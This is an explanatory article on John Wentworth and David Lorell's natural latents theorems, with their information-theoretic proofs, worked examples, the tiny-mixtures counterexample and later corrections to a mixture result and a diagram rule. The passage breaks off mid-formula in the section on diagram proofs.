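# Natural latents theorems and their published corrections

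## What is a natural latent?

A natural latent is a hidden variable in a probabilistic model that accounts for everything two parts of the world have in common, and that an observer can work out from either part alone. The usual example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Given the temperature, knowing the microscopic state of one region adds practically no information about the state of a distant region, and a thermometer gives the same reading in both. John Wentworth and David Lorell introduced the term. *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an episode of the AI alignment podcast AXRP, describes Wentworth as an independent researcher who works on formalising abstraction. He and Lorell publish mostly on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The fullest paper on their results is Wentworth and Lorell (2025), *Natural Latents*, funded by the Long Term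 Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

The paper starts with two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions using different models. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, a May 2024 post, Alice treats a long list of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large neural network. Alice's model has a variable for the die's bias, and she wants to know whether anything in Bob's network corresponds to it. In general, nothing has to. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine famously made the point that two theories can agree on every observation and share no internal structure.

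Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can guarantee, without looking inside Bob's model, that her variable is a function of Bob's. They assume that the agents agree on the joint distribution of some observables and on how to divide these into parts X1 and X2, and that Bob's hidden variables fully explain the dependence between X1 and X2. The agents may disagree about everything else. Their core theorem is that, under these assumptions, a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee.

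### Latents and measures of information

P[X] is the joint distribution of the observables. A latent Λ is an extra variable defined by the conditional distribution P[Λ|X], which gives the probability of each value of Λ for each possible state of the observables. For the bias of a die, P[Λ|X] is the posterior distribution over biases after seeing the rolls. Both agents already accept P[X], so an agent only has to choose P[Λ|X], and the two distributions together fix the joint distribution of Λ and X. Defining the latent this way can look backwards, since one normally thinks of the bias as producing the rolls. *Natural Latents: The Math*, the 2023 post in which Wentworth and Lorell first set out the theory, has an appendix on this convention.

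Four quantities from information theory do the rest of the work. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit.

The entropy H(X) = −Σ P[x] log P[x] measures uncertainty about X. It is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify X. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after learning X, and it is zero exactly when X determines Y.

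The conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z) is how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X for someone who already knows Z. It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Z. Dropping Z gives the ordinary mutual information I(X;Y).

The KL divergence D(P‖Q) = Σ P[x] log(P[x]/Q[x]) measures how far a distribution Q is from the true distribution P. It equals the average number of extra bits needed to encode data from P with a code built for Q, and it is zero only if P and Q are the same.

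### Mediation and redundancy

A latent mediates between X1 and X2 if the two are independent given the latent:

P[X1,X2|Λ] = P[X1|Λ] P[X2|Λ].

Λ mediates between X1 and X2 if, once Λ is known, X1 gives no further information about X2. For example, the bias of a die mediates between two batches of rolls, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about the second batch from the first.

Redundancy is the less familiar condition. Each observable alone must carry what all of them together carry about the latent, so that

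P[Λ|X1,X2] = P[Λ|X1] = P[Λ|X2].

A latent that satisfies this is a redund. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which you can tell from any small patch of the bicycle's frame. A natural latent is both a mediator, so it must include everything the observables share, and a redund, so it must exclude anything that only one of them has.

Real cases hardly ever meet either condition exactly, so the theory needs a measure of failure. Wentworth and Lorell write each condition as a diagram, a small network of arrows that stands for a factorisation of the joint distribution. The error of a diagram is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the factorised one. For mediation the arrows run from Λ to X1 and from Λ to X2, and the factorised distribution is P[Λ] P[X1|Λ] P[X2|Λ]. The factor P[Λ] cancels inside the logarithm, and what remains is

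Σ P[x1,x2,λ] log( P[x1,x2|λ] / (P[x1|λ] P[x2|λ]) ) = I(X1;X2|Λ).

In the redundancy diagram, X1 lies between X2 and Λ, so the factorised distribution is P[X1,X2] P[Λ|X1]. This time P[X1,X2] cancels, leaving the average of log( P[λ|x1,x2] / P[λ|x1] ), which is I(Λ;X2|X1). Swapping X1 and X2 gives I(Λ;X1|X2).

The KL divergence is useful partly because it is zero exactly when the factorisation holds. It also splits into a separate term for each variable in a diagram, so errors can be carried through a proof in several steps and added up at the end.

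Λ is a stochastic natural latent over X1 and X2 when I(X1;X2|Λ), I(Λ;X1|X2) and I(Λ;X2|X1) are all small. A deterministic natural latent must meet a stricter redundancy condition, in which each observable alone nearly determines Λ. The diagram for this condition has two copies of Λ, both with X1 as their only parent. Two copies of one variable can be independent given X1 only if X1 fully determines that variable. Because the copies always agree, their true joint probability with X1 is P[x1] P[λ|x1], while the diagram gives P[x1] P[λ|x1]². The diagram's error is the average logarithm of the ratio between them, 1/P[λ|x1], which equals H(Λ|X1). In *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, the July 2024 post that set out this version, "approximately determined" means only that this conditional entropy is close to zero.

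The stochastic and deterministic errors differ by a single term:

H(Λ|X1) = I(Λ;X2|X1) + H(Λ|X1,X2).

The last term is the uncertainty about Λ that remains when both observables are known. Since it cannot be negative, every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, with errors no larger. A stochastic natural latent need not be deterministic, because it may contain any amount of noise unrelated to the observables.

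### A shared bit

Let B, U1 and U2 be independent fair coin flips, each coded as 0 or 1. Let the observables be X1 = (B,U1) and X2 = (B,U2). They share one bit, B, and each has one bit of its own, so I(X1;X2) = 1.

If Λ = B, conditioning on Λ leaves only U1 uncertain in X1 and only U2 uncertain in X2. U1 and U2 are independent, so the mediation error is 0. Each observable contains B as a component, so H(B|X1) = H(B|X2) = 0. B is therefore an exact deterministic natural latent, and its stochastic errors are also 0.

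If C is another fair coin flip, independent of everything else, then Λ = (B,C) still satisfies mediation exactly, since C has no bearing on X1 or X2. Redundancy also holds exactly. Given X1, the only uncertainty left in Λ is the one bit from C, and learning X2 doesn't reduce it, so I(Λ;X2|X1) = 1 − 1 = 0. Likewise, I(Λ;X1|X2) = 0. (B,C) therefore satisfies the stochastic definition as well as B does, but it fails both redundancy conditions of the deterministic definition, because H(Λ|X1) = H(Λ|X2) = 1 bit. In the March draft of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) also appended a coin flip to show that two stochastic natural latents need not be functions of each other, even when they hold the same information about the observables.

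Two cruder latents are useful for comparison. One is a constant, which has the same value whatever happens; the other simply copies X1. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, worked out their errors for any pair of observables. In the present example all the errors, in bits, are:

| Latent Λ | I(X1;X2\|Λ) | I(Λ;X1\|X2) | I(Λ;X2\|X1) | H(Λ\|X1) | H(Λ\|X2) |
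|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (B,C) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Constant | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of X1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The constant leaves out the shared bit, so it fails to mediate. The copy includes U1, which X2 contains no information about. Both can be constructed for every distribution, so some deterministic latent always exists if a large enough error is allowed. The interesting question is how small the error can be. A commenter on Harwood and Gillen's post showed that with k shared bits and k private bits on each side, the constant and both copies have an error of k bits, while the shared string is an exact natural latent.

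### The block picture

The shared bit shows up plainly in a table of the joint distribution, with a row for each value of X1 and a column for each value of X2:

| | X2 = (0,0) | X2 = (0,1) | X2 = (1,0) | X2 = (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = (0,0) | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = (0,1) | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = (1,0) | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| X1 = (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The non-empty cells form two blocks. No row or column has non-empty cells in both, and X1 and X2 are independent inside each block. B is the label of the block. Every distribution with an exact natural latent has this structure, though the number and size of the blocks vary. The first half of the short proof appears in Csirmaz (2023), *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem*, which concerns a much older result in information theory.

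Suppose Λ is an exact stochastic natural latent. The condition I(Λ;X2|X1) = 0 means that, for a fixed X1, the distribution of Λ does not change with X2, so it is the same in every non-empty cell of a row. The other redundancy condition makes it the same in every non-empty cell of a column. The distribution therefore stays the same along any path that moves along rows and columns and steps only on non-empty cells. A block, labeled G, is the set of cells that such paths can reach from a given non-empty cell. Either observable alone determines G, and Λ depends on the observables only through G.

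Mediation supplies the second half. Because G is a function of X1, the chain rule for mutual information gives

I(X1;X2|Λ) = I(G;X2|Λ) + I(X1;X2|Λ,G).

The left side is zero and neither term on the right can be negative, so both are zero. The second term equals I(X1;X2|G), because Λ gives no further information about the observables once G is known. The observables are therefore independent within each block, and G is a deterministic natural latent with zero error. The first term equals H(G|Λ), because X2 also determines G. So Λ determines the block label, and anything else in Λ is noise of the kind that C contributed above.

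Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran (2012), in *Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling*, had already proved that an exact stochastic latent implies an exact deterministic one. They were studying a problem in cryptography and used different terms. A variable that "perfectly resolves" a pair is an exact deterministic natural latent, and their "tension" consists of the same three mutual informations that Wentworth and Lorell use as errors. They also observed that a suitable variable can always make any two of the three zero, as the constant and the copy do in the table of errors, so the three are informative only when taken together.

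Their paper connects natural latents to two older ideas of what two variables have in common. In the 1970s, Gács and Körner looked for the largest variable that each observable determines, which is an exact redund. Such a variable cannot hold more than I(X1;X2) bits. Wyner looked for the smallest variable that makes the observables independent, which is an exact mediator and always holds at least I(X1;X2) bits of information about them. For most distributions, the largest redund holds less than I(X1;X2) bits and the smallest mediator holds more. In the shared-bit example, both hold exactly I(X1;X2), which is one bit. In general, an exact natural latent exists if and only if the largest redund is also a mediator.

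The exact case depends on cells with probability zero. If every cell is positive, a walk can reach the whole table, so there is only one block, and an exact natural latent exists only if X1 and X2 are independent, in which case a constant will do. If the two copies of B disagree with a small probability δ, each empty cell now has probability δ/8 and each full one (1−δ)/8, and no exact natural latent exists. The copy of B inside X1 is still an approximate one. It mediates perfectly, X1 determines it, and the only error is the uncertainty about it given X2, which is 0.081 bits for δ = 0.01, compared with an error of 0.92 bits for a constant.

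The blocks are still easy to identify in this case, but other approximate latents have no obvious blocks behind them. For example, the bias of a die varies continuously. Estimates from two long batches of rolls agree closely on its leading digits, but neither batch provides much information about the later ones, so the full bias is at best a stochastic natural latent. Getting a deterministic one requires rounding the bias coarsely enough that each batch determines the rounded value, but finely enough that this value still mediates between the batches. According to the conversion theorem, a good deterministic latent must exist whenever a good stochastic one does, here and in every other approximate case.

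### More than two observables

With many observables, redundancy can mean two different things. Weak redundancy means that one can discard any single Xj and lose almost no information about Λ. Strong redundancy means that any single Xj gives almost all of that information by itself. For example, any 999 of 1,000 rolls of a die give nearly the same estimate of its bias as the full set, but a single roll gives hardly any estimate, so the redundancy is only weak. The temperature of a bucket of water is strongly redundant, because a thermometer in any one part of the water is enough to measure it.

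A numerical test in *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, a June 2024 post, shows the size of the difference. The latent θ had a standard normal distribution, and the observables were 24 measurements of θ, each with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5. The weak redundancy error was 0.030 bits and the strong one was 2.139 bits. Both can be checked by hand from the variance of θ given the measurements, which is 1/5 after one measurement, 1/93 after 23 and 1/97 after all 24. The weak error is half the base-2 logarithm of 97/93, and the strong error is half that of 97/5.

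Wentworth and Lorell usually group the observables into two or three large chunks and require strong redundancy between the chunks. With two halves of twelve measurements each, the error falls to 0.49 bits. More measurements would not reduce it further, because half of the data always leaves about twice as much variance as all of it, which adds about half a bit of error. Whether half a bit is small depends on how much information the halves share, which is 2.3 bits here and grows slowly with the number of measurements. Grouping does not help when there are too few data. For example, two flips of a coin of unknown bias have no good natural latent, because neither flip comes close to identifying the bias.

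Neither version fits everyday concepts very well. Comments on the March 2024 post *Natural Latents: The Concepts* use a dog as an example. Strong redundancy over atoms is too strict, since nobody can recognise a dog from one of its atoms. One could also remove far more than a single atom and still see a dog, so weak redundancy is too weak a condition.

The version used also changed over time, so theorems with similar names differ. The 2023 post and the March 2025 draft use weak redundancy and stochastic latents, while the September 2025 paper uses strong redundancy and conditional entropies. For two observables, weak and strong redundancy are the same, because leaving out one observable leaves only the other.

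## What did the 2023 and 2024 theorems prove, and do they hold?

Wentworth and Lorell's core theorem has two forms, one from 2023 for stochastic latents and one from 2024 for deterministic latents. Both are correct, and for two observables each can be proved in a few lines using only standard facts about mutual information. Both assume that the two agents agree exactly on the distribution of the observables, and in June 2024 Wentworth showed how much the results depend on that assumption.

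### The fundamental theorem

In their 2023 post, Wentworth and Lorell call their main result the fundamental theorem. It concerns two latents, Λ and Λ', over the same observables X = (X1,X2), and it has three conditions:

1. Λ mediates between X1 and X2, with error I(X1;X2|Λ).
2. Λ' is a redund, with errors I(Λ';X1|X2) and I(Λ';X2|X1).
3. Λ and Λ' are independent given X, with error I(Λ;Λ'|X).

If all three conditions hold exactly, Λ mediates between Λ' and the observables X, so I(Λ';X|Λ) = 0. Once Λ is known, Λ' provides no further information about X. If the conditions hold only approximately, I(Λ';X|Λ) is at most 2(ε1+ε2+ε3), where εi is the largest error in condition i.

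For two distant regions of a gas, Λ could be the pressure and temperature, and Λ' could be a single bit that records whether the temperature is above 50°C. Either region is enough to determine the bit, and so are the pressure and temperature. The theorem also allows many other choices of Λ, such as the pressure and temperature plus an unrelated die roll, or the complete microscopic state of one region.

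Wentworth and Lorell picture Λ as a pipe between X1 and X2. Information can pass between the two observables only through the pipe, so any information they share must have gone through it.

The third condition is needed because the conclusion can fail even when the first two hold exactly. In the shared-bit example, where X1 = (B,U1) and X2 = (B,U2), let C be a separate coin flip. Then Λ = (B,C) is an exact mediator. Let Λ' be the exclusive or of C and U1, which is 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when they match. Λ' is independent of both observables, so it passes the stochastic redundancy test with zero error. But someone who knows Λ also knows C, and can combine it with Λ' to recover U1, so I(Λ';X|Λ) is one bit.

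Alice's and Bob's models do not settle whether the third condition holds. Each model specifies how that agent's latent relates to X, but neither specifies how the two latents relate to each other once X is known. In their March 2025 draft, Wentworth and Lorell treat this as a remaining degree of freedom and remove it by resampling. Alice discards her latent and draws a new value from P[Λ|X] with fresh randomness. The new latent has the same joint distribution with X as the old one, so its mediation and redundancy errors do not change. It is related to Bob's latent only through X.

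Resampling a latent means drawing a random value from its posterior distribution, not replacing it with the best estimate. For a die of unknown bias, the resampled latent is a random draw from the posterior distribution over biases. The exact frequencies of the faces would not work, because the frequencies and all the rolls but one are enough to work out the missing roll by counting. The frequencies therefore satisfy neither mediation nor weak redundancy. The posterior draw is slightly noisy, so it does not reveal the exact counts. Wentworth and Lorell warn that the subtlest mistakes in using natural latents tend to come from this point.

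The 2023 theorem also covers a variable Z that represents the rest of the world. Z may depend on X in any way, as the gas between two regions does. X1 and X2 must still be independent given Λ, and Z must provide no further information about Λ' given either X1 or X2 alone. Λ then mediates between Λ' and the pair (X,Z).

### A proof without diagrams

Wentworth and Lorell proved the theorem by rearranging diagrams, using their rules from *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*. One of the diagram rules from 2023 was wrong, so a proof without diagrams is useful. Aram Ebtekar wrote one in response to the September 2025 paper, as an exercise to help his own understanding. He restated both forms of the theorem in terms of mutual information and proved them again. The argument below follows his approach for two observables.

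The chain rule splits the quantity to be bounded into two terms:

I(Λ';X|Λ) = I(Λ';X1|Λ) + I(Λ';X2|Λ,X1).

The first term cannot shrink if X2 joins Λ', so

I(Λ';X1|Λ) ≤ I(Λ',X2;X1|Λ) = I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ';X1|Λ,X2).

The mediation error has now appeared. The two terms still to be bounded, I(Λ';X1|Λ,X2) and I(Λ';X2|Λ,X1), would be the redundancy errors if they did not also condition on Λ. To remove Λ from the first of them, expand I(Λ';X1,Λ|X2) in both orders:

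I(Λ';X1|X2) + I(Λ';Λ|X) = I(Λ';Λ|X2) + I(Λ';X1|Λ,X2).

Since I(Λ';Λ|X2) cannot be negative, I(Λ';X1|Λ,X2) is at most I(Λ';X1|X2) + I(Λ;Λ'|X). The same argument with X1 and X2 swapped deals with the other term. Adding everything up gives

I(Λ';X|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ';X1|X2) + I(Λ';X2|X1) + 2 I(Λ;Λ'|X).

Every term on the right is an error in one of the three conditions, so the theorem holds. If Alice resamples her latent, the last term vanishes. In the exclusive-or example, the first three terms are 0 and the last is 2 bits, consistent with the actual failure of 1 bit.

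Ebtekar bounds each observable's contribution separately and then sums over all n, which gives n times the sum of the three errors. For two observables this is 2(ε1+ε2+ε3), the 2023 bound. The version above is slightly tighter because it counts the mediation error once. For larger n, both his bound and the original grow with the number of observables, which is one reason to group many observables into two halves. His mediation condition is a little weaker than the original because it only requires each observable to be nearly independent of the others given Λ. The diagram's error measures the dependence among all the observables at once, which is always at least as large.

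Ebtekar also points out that his proofs work almost unchanged if entropy is replaced with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. The argument then applies to particular values of the variables, which may appeal to readers who doubt that two agents' latents have a joint distribution.

### Minimality, maximality and uniqueness

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, so the theorem applies to it in either role. Let Λ be a resampled natural latent.

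Suppose first that Λ'' is any other mediator. With Λ in the role of the redund, the theorem gives

I(Λ;X|Λ'') ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ'') + I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1).

Every mediator therefore carries nearly all the information about X that Λ carries. This property is called minimality, because Λ is the least informative mediator. Bob's latent is a mediator by assumption, so the inequality also provides Alice's guarantee.

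Now take Λ as the mediator and let Λ' be any other redund. The theorem bounds I(Λ';X|Λ) in the same way, so Λ is maximal, meaning that it carries nearly all the information about X that any redund carries.

The converse of minimality has a short proof. X1 is itself an exact mediator, because nothing about X1 remains unknown once X1 is given. If Λ is minimal, then I(Λ;X|X1) must be small, and this equals I(Λ;X2|X1), one of the two redundancy errors. Using X2 as the mediator bounds the other. So a mediator has to be a natural latent if the guarantee is to hold for every latent Bob might choose. Wentworth and Lorell take this as the justification for the word "natural". The result is as strong as one could want for the models they consider, but it does not cover a Bob whose latents leave some of the dependence between X1 and X2 unexplained.

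If Λ and Λ' are both natural latents, the theorem applies in both directions, so each contains nearly all the information about X that the other does. They may still differ in noise, as B and (B,C) do.

To remove such noise, the 2023 post defines a standard form, which replaces the value of Λ with the distribution P[X|Λ]. Values of Λ that imply the same distribution over X then merge into one. For (B,C), this merges the two values of C and leaves only B. If two exact natural latents Λ and Λ' are independent given X, then P[X|Λ] and P[X|Λ'] both equal P[X|Λ,Λ'], so their standard forms are identical.

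In the approximate case, C can be very slightly correlated with U1. (B,C) is then still a good stochastic natural latent, but its four values now imply four slightly different distributions over X. The standard form keeps all four values distinct, so it retains nearly one bit of noise. Two standard forms can therefore be close as distributions but have high entropy given each other.

### The deterministic form

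On 12 June 2024 Wentworth and Lorell added a section to the 2023 post about natural latents that X nearly determines. Such latents have little room for noise, and two of them are approximately isomorphic, which means that each has low entropy given the other. The argument starts from

H(Λ'|Λ) = I(Λ';X|Λ) + H(Λ'|Λ,X).

The fundamental theorem bounds the first term, and the second is at most H(Λ'|X), which is small by assumption. The same argument with the latents swapped bounds H(Λ|Λ').

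A month later, in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, they assumed from the start that each observable alone nearly determines the redund, and this made the theory much shorter. The 2025 paper gives the resulting theorem the name Mediator Determines Redund. If Λ mediates between X1 and X2, and each observable nearly determines Λ', then Λ nearly determines Λ':

H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ'|X1) + H(Λ'|X2).

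The proof has four steps.

1. By the definition of conditional mutual information, H(Λ'|Λ) = I(Λ';X1|Λ) + H(Λ'|Λ,X1).
2. Extra knowledge never increases entropy on average, so H(Λ'|Λ,X1) ≤ H(Λ'|X1).
3. As in the stochastic proof, I(Λ';X1|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ';X1|Λ,X2).
4. Mutual information never exceeds entropy, so I(Λ';X1|Λ,X2) ≤ H(Λ'|Λ,X2) ≤ H(Λ'|X2).

Substituting steps 2 to 4 into step 1 gives the inequality. Ebtekar's proof of this form also uses the definition of conditional mutual information and a few standard inequalities. He states the inequality for any two non-overlapping groups of observables, so the bound does not depend on the total number of observables.

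The original proof uses diagrams and a result that Wentworth and Lorell call the Dangly Bit Lemma. By this lemma, if X1 nearly determines Λ', we can add a copy of Λ' as a child of X1 in any diagram. This raises the diagram's error by the mutual information between the new copy and the other variables given X1, which is at most H(Λ'|X1). The proof starts from the mediation diagram, with arrows from Λ to X1 and to X2, and adds one copy of Λ' as a child of X1 and another as a child of X2. Removing X1 and X2 then leaves Λ with the two copies of Λ' as children. This step does not increase the total error, because ignoring variables never increases a KL divergence. The final diagram's error is H(Λ'|Λ), and the bound on it is the same as Ebtekar's.

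The third condition of the 2023 theorem is gone because it is no longer needed. It stopped Λ and Λ' from sharing noise that X does not explain, but I(Λ;Λ'|X) is at most H(Λ'|X), which is now small. The exclusive-or latent no longer counts as a redund, because H(Λ'|X1) and H(Λ'|X2) are each one bit.

| | Stochastic form (2023) | Deterministic form (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation error | I(X1;X2\|Λ) | I(X1;X2\|Λ) |
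| Redundancy errors | I(Λ';X1\|X2), I(Λ';X2\|X1) | H(Λ'\|X1), H(Λ'\|X2) |
| Link between the latents | Independent given X | No condition |
| Conclusion | I(Λ';X\|Λ) is small | H(Λ'\|Λ) is small |
| Published bound, two observables | 2(ε1+ε2+ε3) | ε_med + 2ε_red |
| Natural latents are unique up to | Noise unrelated to X | Relabelling of values |

Substituting the stochastic bound into the June addendum's equation and using H(Λ'|Λ,X) + I(Λ;Λ'|X) = H(Λ'|X) recovers the deterministic bound exactly, so the two forms are consistent. The later form has a stronger conclusion but requires a stronger assumption about the redund.

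Minimality, maximality and uniqueness carry over. *Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs* defines a minimal mediator as one that has entropy below ε given any other mediator. Two minimal mediators are therefore approximately isomorphic, since each must be nearly a function of the other. The theorem shows that every deterministic natural latent is minimal in this sense. It also guarantees that Alice's latent is nearly a function of Bob's, without any resampling. Wentworth and Lorell gave this simpler guarantee as their reason for rewriting the March draft, which had an "ugly and confusing caveat" throughout.

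### Two batches of 1,000 coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bounds with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Someone flips it 2,000 times. X1 is the first 1,000 flips, X2 is the second 1,000, and Λ is the bias. Λ' is the median of X1, meaning whichever of heads or tails was more common, with a tie counted as heads.

The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is 0. The first batch determines its own median, so H(Λ'|X1) = 0. The second batch usually has the same median, but the two can differ when the bias is close to one half. Only the number of heads in each batch matters, so the remaining error, H(Λ'|X2), is a sum over 1,001 × 1,001 pairs of counts. Wentworth and Lorell computed it as 0.058 bits.

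They also give a rough check. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03, so the median is substantially uncertain only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has prior probability 0.06. In that range the uncertainty is roughly one bit, so the average uncertainty should be near 0.06 bits.

The published bound uses a single ε_red for both redundancy conditions, so it counts 0.058 twice and gives about 0.12 bits. The 2023 bound gives the same figure. But the first batch has no redundancy error at all, and the inequality with separate terms gives

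H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ 0 + 0 + 0.058 = 0.058 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell leave this improvement as an exercise. The stochastic inequality gives 0.058 as well, because I(Λ';X2|X1) = 0 and I(Λ';X1|X2) = H(Λ'|X2).

The true value of H(Λ'|Λ) is smaller still, about 0.041 bits. Predicting the first batch's median from the bias involves only that batch's sampling error, whereas predicting it from the second batch adds the second batch's error. Using the bias therefore makes both the spread and the entropy smaller by a factor of √2. The chance of a wrong best guess is never more than half the conditional entropy in bits, so an entropy of at most 0.058 bits guarantees that someone who knows the bias can name the median with at most a 2.9 percent chance of error. The actual chance is about 1.3 percent.

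With longer batches the median's error falls in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of flips halves it. If the bias itself is used as Λ', its redundancy error with respect to each batch stays at about half a bit however long the batches are, as with the noisy measurements split into halves. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) finds the same for two equally long runs of rolls of a biased die. With two such errors the stochastic bound is about one bit, and more flips do not reduce it. The theorem is valid for both latents but gives a much stronger guarantee for the median.

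### Tiny mixtures

The theorems so far assume that Alice and Bob have exactly the same P[X]. Real agents never will, so we would like a theorem for agents whose distributions are merely close. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth, June 2024) showed that the obvious version of this theorem fails, because a KL divergence of at most ε between two distributions does not guarantee that their natural latents carry the same information about X to within some constant multiple of ε.

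The counterexample is a communication channel that either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. X1 is a string of one million bits going in, and X2 is the million bits coming out. Under the distribution P0, X1 is uniformly random and X2 is a copy of it. Under Q0, X1 and X2 are uniformly random and independent. Each agent is almost certain about the channel but gives the other possibility a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion:

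P = (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) P0 + 2⁻⁵⁰ Q0

Q = 2⁻⁵⁰ P0 + (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) Q0.

The KL divergence between P and Q is about 50 bits in either direction, which is small compared with the million bits in X1. For an agent who believes P, the whole string X1 is an excellent natural latent. It mediates exactly and X1 determines it, so the only error is its entropy given X2. That error is about 2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000, or roughly 2⁻³⁰ bits, because the channel has only a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of being broken. For an agent who believes Q, a constant is an equally good natural latent. Its redundancy is perfect, and its mediation error is the mutual information between X1 and X2, which is also about 2⁻³⁰ bits. Both agents therefore have natural latents with errors of about a billionth of a bit, even though the first latent contains a million bits of information about X and the second contains none.

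With N bits and a mixing probability of 2⁻ᴹ, the errors are about N/2ᴹ, the KL divergence is about M, and the latents differ by N bits. Setting M = 2 log₂ N makes the errors about 1/N and the divergence about 2 log₂ N. As N grows, the errors for both latents approach zero while the gap between the latents grows exponentially in the divergence, so the hoped-for bound fails for any choice of constant.

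None of this contradicts the fundamental theorem, which compares two latents under one distribution. Here each latent is natural only under its own distribution. Under P, the constant has a mediation error of about a million bits, since it explains none of the agreement between input and output. The theorem then allows the latents to differ by a million bits, which they do. The proof is sound, but it assumes exact agreement on P[X]. The result can fail without that assumption, and the error terms don't account for approximate agreement.

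The limit's practical importance is debatable. Some readers of the post doubted that this kind of robustness is even desirable. A short scientific paper reporting one decisive experiment contains few bits, yet it can properly change how a researcher divides up a whole subject. Fifty bits is also a lot of evidence, enough to overturn odds of a quadrillion to one. *Minimal motivation of natural latents* calls tiny mixtures the "main remaining loophole" and notes that the agents could in principle settle their disagreement by experiment, since they make different predictions. In the channel example, a single transmission would be enough. If the output matches the input, the evidence favours the working channel by a factor of about 2 to the power of a million, and if it differs, the working channel is impossible. The limit is a more serious problem for agents who cannot run the test, or who don't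 know which of their many small disagreements needs one.

### Latents that work across a mixture

In the channel example, the agents could have used the same latent. Let M equal X1 when X1 = X2 and be blank otherwise. The table gives each candidate's largest deterministic error in bits.

| Latent | Under P | Under Q |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | about 10⁻⁹ | about 1,000,000 |
| Constant | about 1,000,000 | about 10⁻⁹ |
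| M | about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

M is nearly always X1 under P and nearly always blank under Q, so it agrees with each agent's first choice, as uniqueness requires. It is also a better natural latent than either first choice. One reader suggested that a realistic agent with two incompatible hypotheses would keep a separate latent for each, along with probabilities for which one applies, and M does something similar. But small naturality errors alone do not lead an agent to M, because both agents started with errors of a billionth of a bit and had no obvious reason to look for a better latent.

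*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* considers a more general recipe, which draws a new value of each observable from its distribution given the others and uses the new values as the latent. This nearly always produces the transmitted string under P and noise under Q, so the two latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal about X. However, the agents largely agree on what each value of the latent would imply about X, since their distributions over X given the same value differ by only about 100 bits on average. An addition of 9 July 2024 extends this result to any pair of distributions, but the bound grows with the number of observables, and the post calls the bound mediocre.

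*A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* gave a further partial answer in August 2024. Its motivating question was what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car. The formal setting mixes several distributions P1,…,Pk over the same observables, with weights α1,…,αk. A single latent, with one fixed rule P[Λ|X], is natural over the mixture, and the post examines when it is also natural over each component.

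The simplest version requires the latent's errors to stay below ε for every choice of weights. One such choice puts all the weight on a single component, so the latent is natural over each component with the same ε. M meets this requirement with ε of about one bit, because its redundancy error is largest when the working and broken channels are equally likely. This version is true, though the post calls it trivial.

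The other version has weaker assumptions. The errors need to be below ε only at the actual weights, and small changes in the weights must leave them unchanged to first order. The stated conclusion is that the errors over component Pj are at most ε/αj. This is correct for redundancy, even without the condition on small changes, because the redundancy error of a mixture is at least the weighted average of its components' redundancy errors.

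The claim is false for mediation. Suppose X1 and X2 are fair bits that are always equal under P1 and always opposite under P2. In an even mixture of P1 and P2, the bits are independent, so a constant is an exact natural latent with ε = 0. Because zero is the lowest possible error, small changes in the mixture weights have no first-order effect, and all the assumptions hold. The claimed bound for P1 is therefore 0, but the constant's mediation error under P1 is one bit. The published proof goes wrong after it applies Jensen's inequality, where it treats an average taken under one component as if it were taken under each component in turn.

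A weaker bound still holds when small changes have no first-order effect. The mediation error over Pj is then at most ε plus the KL divergence from Pj to the mixture, and that divergence is at most log(1/αj). The two-bit example reaches this limit, with 0 + log₂ 2 = 1 bit. For a component with a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰, the divergence term can add up to 50 bits, so the bound is useful when the observables share a million bits but not when they share ten. The fundamental theorem and its deterministic form do not rely on the August result, so the mistake does not affect either.

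## Which rule for manipulating diagrams was wrong?

The faulty rule allowed reordering the nodes of a complete subgraph (a set of nodes with an arrow between every pair) without increasing the error. It was one of several minor "bookkeeping rules" in *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*, which Wentworth and Lorell published on 16 November 2023, six weeks before the fundamental theorem. Their original proof of the theorem reorders a complete subgraph, but only in a case where the step is valid.

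### How a diagram proof works

A proof starts with diagrams that the distribution P satisfies, exactly or within some error, and uses rules to combine them into new ones. Each rule bounds the new diagram's error, so a proof of the exact case also gives a result for the approximate case.

Most of the bounds come from splitting the error into one term per variable. Put the variables in an order in which every arrow runs from an earlier variable to a later one. The error of the diagram is then

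Σ I(Xi; X<i | Xpa(i)),

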